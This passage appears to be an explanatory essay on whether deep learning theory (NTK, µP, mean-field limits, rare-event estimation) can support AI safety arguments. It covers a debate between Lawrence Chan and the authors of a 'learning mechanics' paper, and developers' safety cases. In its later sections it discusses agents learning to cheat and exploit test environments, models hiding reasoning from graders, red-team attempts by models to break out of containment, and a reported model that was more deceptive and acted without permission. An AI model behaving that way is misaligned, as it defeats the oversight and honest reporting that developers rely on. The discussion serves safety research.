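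Others have since found the same pattern. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), the probabilities of good and bad programs both fell under DPO, while imitation alone kept raising those of the good ones. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, attributes the pattern to oversized gradients from rejected answers that the model already finds unlikely, not to preference training as such. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to directions in which the loss curves sharply, and proposes an optimizer that avoids them. These explanations are compatible, since unlikely rejected answers can produce large gradients and the curvature can amplify their effect.

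Researchers have also used the formula for other problems. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies it to over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests, but only for the first token of the answer. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), extends it to a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates new answers for every update. The single-step formula still works there because it doesn't need a fixed training set.

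### The kernel as an informal picture

People who discuss alignment also use the NTK as an intuitive picture, without computing it. In this picture, an update on one example shifts the network's output in the same way on similar examples, which are those that produce similar activations in the hidden neurons. This can support an optimistic argument about language models. The argument is that they get most of their abilities by imitating what people chose to do in particular circumstances, so in similar new circumstances they should choose as people would, and people usually don't grab power.

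The picture is right about the direction of a single update only some of the time, because the similarity of the activations is only one of the two factors in Lin's formula for a layer's kernel. The other is the similarity of the derivatives for the two inputs. If the activations have a similarity of 0.9 but the derivatives point in partly opposite directions, with a similarity of −0.5, the kernel value is −0.45. A step that raises the output on the first input lowers it on the second.

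Even when the value is positive, the network's measure of similarity may not be the one that matters to people. In Ren and Sutherland's example of handwritten digits, fours and nines look alike, so a training step that teaches a network to recognize a four also makes it more likely to call a nine a four. A language model might likewise treat two situations as similar because both involve an email from a manager, although only one gives it the chance to take over an account. The optimistic argument works only if the model carries human restraint over to the second situation. The kernel picture alone doesn't establish that it will. To find out, one would have to compute the kernel for that model and those situations, then check that it still held after further training.

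### Predicting a wide network's average output without running it

The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, has used large width differently. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of one particular untrained MLP (a fully connected network) over random inputs. The usual method is to run the network on many inputs and average the outputs, but they calculate the estimate from the network's weights.

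The average output of a neuron in the first layer is easy to calculate. If the inputs are independent standard normal numbers and the squares of the neuron's weights add up to 2, the weighted sum is normal with variance 2. The average output of a ReLU neuron is then $\sqrt{2}/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.564$. Estimating this average from random inputs, with a typical error of one per cent, would take about 21,000 of them. After the first layer the activations are correlated and no longer normal, so Wu and colleagues describe them by their *cumulants*. The first two orders are the means and covariances, and the higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. The method calculates these layer by layer, up to a chosen order $K$.

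For networks of fixed depth $L$ with polynomial nonlinearities, Wu and colleagues prove that when the target error is small enough, the method can reach it faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width $H$. In experiments with ReLU networks, the squared error shrank as $1/H^K$ at large widths, as the theory predicts. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling at $K=4$. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on $(L/H)^K$. The ratio of depth to width, $L/H$, also limits Roberts and Yaida's expansion.

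They are most interested in rare events, because ordinary training may never encounter a rare but catastrophic failure. In one test, the event was that the input to a neuron in the last hidden layer exceeded a threshold. With the same amount of computation as the new method, sampling could test only 5,695 inputs, so it would usually miss an event with a probability of two in a million. The new method estimated such probabilities with a typical error below 30 per cent. If something similar worked during training, a developer could penalize a dangerous event that the model had never produced.

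This research doesn't use the NTK or the theorem about infinitely wide training. Wu and colleagues point out that most theory of wide networks fixes the input and averages over random weights, while they fix the weights and average over random inputs. Their result therefore concerns one specific network, as a safety claim should. So far the guarantees cover only untrained networks, because they assume the weights are independent random numbers, and training makes the weights depend on the data and on each other. The researchers successfully used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, but the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent. They suspect the estimates became less reliable as the weights changed.

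The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs. A board game or a simulated environment might provide one, but nobody has one for the requests that people send to a language model. Wu and colleagues still conjecture that reasoning from a network's weights, with a record of how training produced them, can match any method of estimation. They call the conjecture bold because it implies that one could predict how often one chess program beats another without having them play. For trained networks, they suggest splitting the weights into a structured part that training selected and a part that is still effectively random. They leave open how to find the structured part, which will probably require the record of training.

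## Whether a theory of averages can answer safety questions

Most infinite-width theory averages over random starting weights, whereas a safety claim usually concerns one trained model. In April 2026 this mismatch came up in a public argument about how theories of training can help with safety. Simon, Kunin and twelve co-authors, including Arthur Jacot, who introduced the NTK, published a case for a scientific theory of deep learning. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, reviewed it sceptically and took back part of his criticism a few days later.

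### The case for a learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues call the emerging theory *learning mechanics*, by analogy with statistical and quantum mechanics. It treats training as motion through the space of weights and mostly predicts aggregate quantities such as the loss, on average rather than in the worst case. They think a good theory has to leave things out, as a map does.

One stated aim of Simon and colleagues is to give safety work rigorous foundations. They expect the theory to help with regulation, because a technology that nobody can clearly describe is difficult to regulate. Rules for bridges can refer to loads and stresses because engineers know which quantities determine whether a bridge stands, but nobody knows the equivalent quantities for language models. Simon and colleagues also argue that if AI systems take over much of the research, people will need a theory they can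 understand, unless they are willing to let those systems police themselves.

Their most developed proposal concerns interpretability. Researchers who look inside networks usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, that it sits in an identifiable part of the network, that it is active on only a few inputs, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. A theory of training might show when these assumptions hold. Suppose an auditor searches a model for a direction that represents deception and finds none. That result is reassuring only if the model would represent deception as a direction.

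Simon and colleagues admit that their theory is too low-level to deal with meaning by itself. They compare it to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. The benefit for safety is therefore indirect, and in their clearest examples of influence between the fields, interpretability influenced theory. For example, interpretability researchers found the trigonometric method for modular addition inside trained networks, and theorists then set out to explain it.

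### Chan's review and his second thoughts

In *Quick Paper Review* (2026), Chan thought the paper argued more convincingly that some theory exists than that such a theory would be useful or broad. He thought theorists had mainly used learning mechanics to explain facts that experimenters already knew. He considered µP the notable exception, but pointed out that one can also derive such rules from experiments or a simple toy model. Engineers had told him privately that academic theories of this kind had not helped them with large language models, though such conversations are weak evidence about a whole industry.

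He objected that the programme is not ambitious enough for safety, and is less ambitious than even the moderate versions of interpretability that aim for rigour. In his words, it offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network", so it can't serve as a rigorous tool for auditing one.

Chan then reread some of the literature and wrote *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* (2026). He had mostly associated infinite width with the NTK, which he still considered a poor description of how networks learn, and he had thought of µP as the work of one exceptional mathematician, Greg Yang. He realized that Yang had built on earlier research at Google Brain into *signal propagation*, which is confusingly also called mean-field theory.

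That research calculates how signals change as they pass through the layers of a random network. If each weight in a wide ReLU layer has variance $c/H$, the layer multiplies the average squared signal by $c/2$. With $c=2$ this average stays the same. With $c=2.2$ it grows by a factor of about 117 over 50 layers, and with $c=1.8$ it shrinks to about half a per cent of its original value. Anyone can check such predictions on a real network before training it.

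Chan changed his mind about the quality of the science. He concluded that this tradition, together with the mean-field limit of 2018, had made cumulative progress and produced predictions that experiments confirmed, and he would now recommend it to young people who like mathematics more than engineering. But his view of its use for auditing had not changed, and he still thought nobody had established why trained networks generalize or which features they learn. When a reader doubted that µP could lead to deep understanding relevant to safety, Chan agreed that µP by itself is not relevant, except perhaps by discouraging people from using the NTK as their toy model.

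### Physics before anyone understood the Sun

Conversations with Dmitry Vaintrob had helped change Chan's mind. Vaintrob asked him to imagine people before the Second World War who feared that the Sun would destroy the Earth. Physicists reached the modern theory of particles by working on partial theories that a critic at the time could have dismissed because none explained the Sun even approximately. Vaintrob expects wide-network limits, toy problems such as modular addition and tools such as sparse autoencoders to lead similarly to robust methods for finding mechanisms inside networks.

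Chan answered that physicists already knew a good deal about the Sun by then. Its spectrum had shown that it consists of hydrogen and helium. They had also found by measurement that four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7 per cent more than one helium nucleus, and Eddington had proposed this difference as the source of the Sun's energy. Deep learning theorists have statistical regularities, such as scaling laws relating loss to model size and data, but in Chan's view they have only a rudimentary idea of how training produces capable systems.

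Chan thought Lord Kelvin was a better comparison. In the nineteenth century, Kelvin calculated that the Sun was around 20 million years old, although the evidence from biology required hundreds of millions. More work with the same physics would not have corrected him, because he did not know about nuclear energy. Chan wants much more research on theory, but he asks anyone who hopes to explain large parts of deep learning to name an insight that earlier theories lacked or produce interesting experimental results.

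Vaintrob's candidate was the mean-field starting point. He cited then-unpublished work with Kaarel Hänni in support. They have since published a proof of one of his claims, that a mean-field Bayesian learner can efficiently learn whatever a small network can compute. Their theorem doesn't imply his claim that mean-field theory also recovers the right algorithm for modular addition, because it concerns which function a learner finds, not how the learner computes it. Vaintrob himself had said that the learner need not find the same mechanism as the small network.

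Recovering a known algorithm is also easier than predicting an unknown one. Chan would find the claim much harder to dismiss if mean-field theory predicted the algorithm in a network nobody had yet reverse-engineered, and researchers then found it there. Repeated failures on problems only slightly harder than modular addition would count against Vaintrob.

### Average behaviour and the worst case

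An average can imply something about bad cases. Let $r$ be the rate at which a trained model does some dangerous thing, which varies from one training run to the next. Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(r\ge a)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb E[r]}{a}.$$

If theorists could prove that the average of $r$ over training runs is at most one in a million, then at most one run in a hundred could have a failure rate of one in 10,000 or more. That might be useful to a developer, but the developer's own run could be one of the exceptions, and a model with a failure rate of one in 10,000 would fail about 1,000 times a day if it answered ten million requests a day. The bound also holds only for requests from the source used to define $r$.

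The theory would also need to be far more precise than it is. Suppose it predicts a language model's average loss of 2.30 to within one per cent, an error of up to 0.023. If the model behaves badly in one response in a million, and each such response adds 10 to the loss, the average rises by only 0.00001, so the prediction would look about as accurate with the bad behaviour as without it.

A theory of averages could still target the dangerous event directly, since a probability is an average too. The Alignment Research Center does this when it estimates the probability of rare events in random networks. If someone predicted how often a *trained* network fails in some rare way, and a very large number of test runs confirmed the prediction, that would answer the objection that average-case methods miss what matters for safety. The objection would be stronger if two networks matched on every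 quantity that learning mechanics predicts but had very different rates of serious failure.

### The typical network and the one in use

Chan's objection about auditing would be much weaker if networks trained in the same way all learned the same thing, because a theory of the typical network would then describe each one. Simon and colleagues present some evidence of such universality. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can produce nearly identical images from the same noise even if their architectures differ. As language models improve, their internal representations also become more similar to those of vision models. However, they cite a 2026 study which found that this apparent convergence depends heavily on how similarity is measured.

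Infinite-width theory gives a reason to expect universality, because in the limits with feature learning that Yang and Hu studied, every random start leads to the same trained function. Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the *Discretization Hypothesis*. They say nobody has yet made it precise or proved it, but that finding a general benefit of finite size that developers can't get any other way would refute it.

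Even if the hypothesis is true, the noise could matter for safety. A weather model's grid can be fine enough to forecast a region's average temperature and still miss a tornado. If some training runs with identical settings and equal loss produced a model that deceives its users while others did not, an auditor would learn little from the infinite limit.

Modular addition suggests how theory and inspection could share the work of an audit. The small transformers that Lin examined all appear to use waves, but the frequencies differ between training runs. An auditor could learn from a theory to look for waves, but would have to inspect the particular network to find their frequencies. That is less than the audit Chan has in mind, but more than he allowed in his review. To persuade him, theorists would probably have to predict a mechanism from the architecture and the data, then show in several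 networks that disabling it changes the behaviour as expected.

### Whether the answer lies in the data

A reader of *Quick Paper Review* thought Chan had drawn the wrong lesson. The reader found deep learning theory quite impressive, but it explains little about the largest language models, which the reader took as a sign that people should look for the answers in the data. The reader compared this to neuroscience, where knowing how a neuron works is necessary but mostly shows how much of the brain's complexity must lie in the way neurons are organized. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but no theory can derive this from the loss functions for the three tasks.

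Results about width are especially open to this objection. µP scales learning rates the same way for a model trained on English prose and for one trained on the same prose with its letters shuffled, although only the first could learn to hold a conversation. The kernel solution and the mean-field equation depend on the data, but only as an input, so they do not explain what makes real text different from noise.

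Simon and colleagues reply that people need both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from it. They hope that a small set of statistics will be enough to predict what a network learns, as it was for the simplified version of Word2Vec. This approach is weak for safety because five poisoned documents among a billion hardly change any average over the text. A summary that predicts the loss well could therefore leave out the documents that cause an unwanted behaviour.

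Chan was unpersuaded for other reasons. He thought the 2016 finding that networks can memorize random labels had already shown that an explanation must refer to the data or to the function being learned. The learner matters too, since a rock cannot generalize from any data. He also did not see why a theory of data would be more useful in practice than a theory of training had been. He preferred the example of *superposition*, the idea that a network can store more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Very simple toy models of superposition led to variants of sparse autoencoders, which at least one leading developer uses in production.

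Experiments could settle part of this. Researchers could train quite different architectures on the same data and compare how often an unwanted behaviour appears. If the behaviour depends on the data regardless of architecture, width and learning rate, a theory of data is the more urgent need. If it appears or disappears on the same data when the learning rate or parameterization changes, safety researchers have a reason to study training dynamics.

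### Agents that make their own training data

Nearly all the results about width concern *supervised learning*, with a fixed set of examples and answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Training raises the average score

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\big],$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the score for an episode $\tau$, and the source $p_\theta$ of the episodes depends on the model's own weights $\theta$.

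Chance can then play a much larger part. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying a certain way of cheating in each episode, and training lasts for 1,000 episodes. In about 37 per cent of training runs the agent never tries it, so training never rewards it. If a single success is enough to turn the cheat into a habit, the average rate of cheating over many runs is about 63 per cent, but nearly every agent cheats either always or almost never.

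Large batches weaken this objection. With a million episodes in every update, about 1,000 would contain the cheat in any run, so all the runs should have the same outcome. The theory would still have to predict how often the agent tries the cheat before this training starts, which depends on what the agent learned earlier from human text.

Simon and colleagues list as an open question whether solvable models of deep nonlinear learning could usefully apply to reinforcement learning. Ren's formula for a single update already covers one form of reinforcement learning, but a safety argument must account for the outcome of many updates. Theorists would have a convincing success if they could forecast, before training, what share of small agents will learn to cheat under various scoring rules. If that share depended on details that no summary of the set-up captures, they would have to give up on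 forecasting agents in this way.

### What developers put in their safety cases

Developers have begun to write down why they believe training a model is safe, so one can ask whether they use any of this theory. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which its *Research and releases* page summarizes as initial guidelines covering technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

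The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning and have three parts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*:

- *Alignment training.* Developers remove tasks that reward cheating, penalize models that exploit their test environments, and keep automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, so that the model does not learn to disguise it.
- *Containment.* They use versions of the model from the middle of training to attack the closed environments in which it runs, then repair the gaps.
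- *Monitoring.* They keep records that nobody can alter, and use live monitors that can alert a person and pause a run.

The measures in the newspaper's account rely on inspecting the data, testing the model and limiting the damage it can do. None of them depends on a theory of training dynamics. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

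OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety cases as a process the company has already introduced. It also explains that containment matters so much during research because OpenAI can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm. The company therefore trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. A theory that reliably predicted a model's behaviour from its training would reduce this dependence on containment, but OpenAI does not claim to have one.

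The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra shows why such a prediction would be useful. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI's researchers raised these concerns during internal testing. If a theory had forecast either change from the training data and settings, developers would have had a reason to include training dynamics in a safety case.

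µP might offer a more modest way in. Because it makes small and large models train alike in some respects, a developer could try a safety measure on a cheap small model and hope that the result carries over. But *Tensor Programs V* tested whether good learning rates carry over, not whether deception or cheating does. Researchers could find out by training agents at several widths under µP and measuring how often each one cheats. If the rate stayed the same or changed predictably with width, Chan would have to reconsider his view that µP is irrelevant to safety. If cheating appeared suddenly in the widest models, a developer could not rely on the small ones as a substitute.
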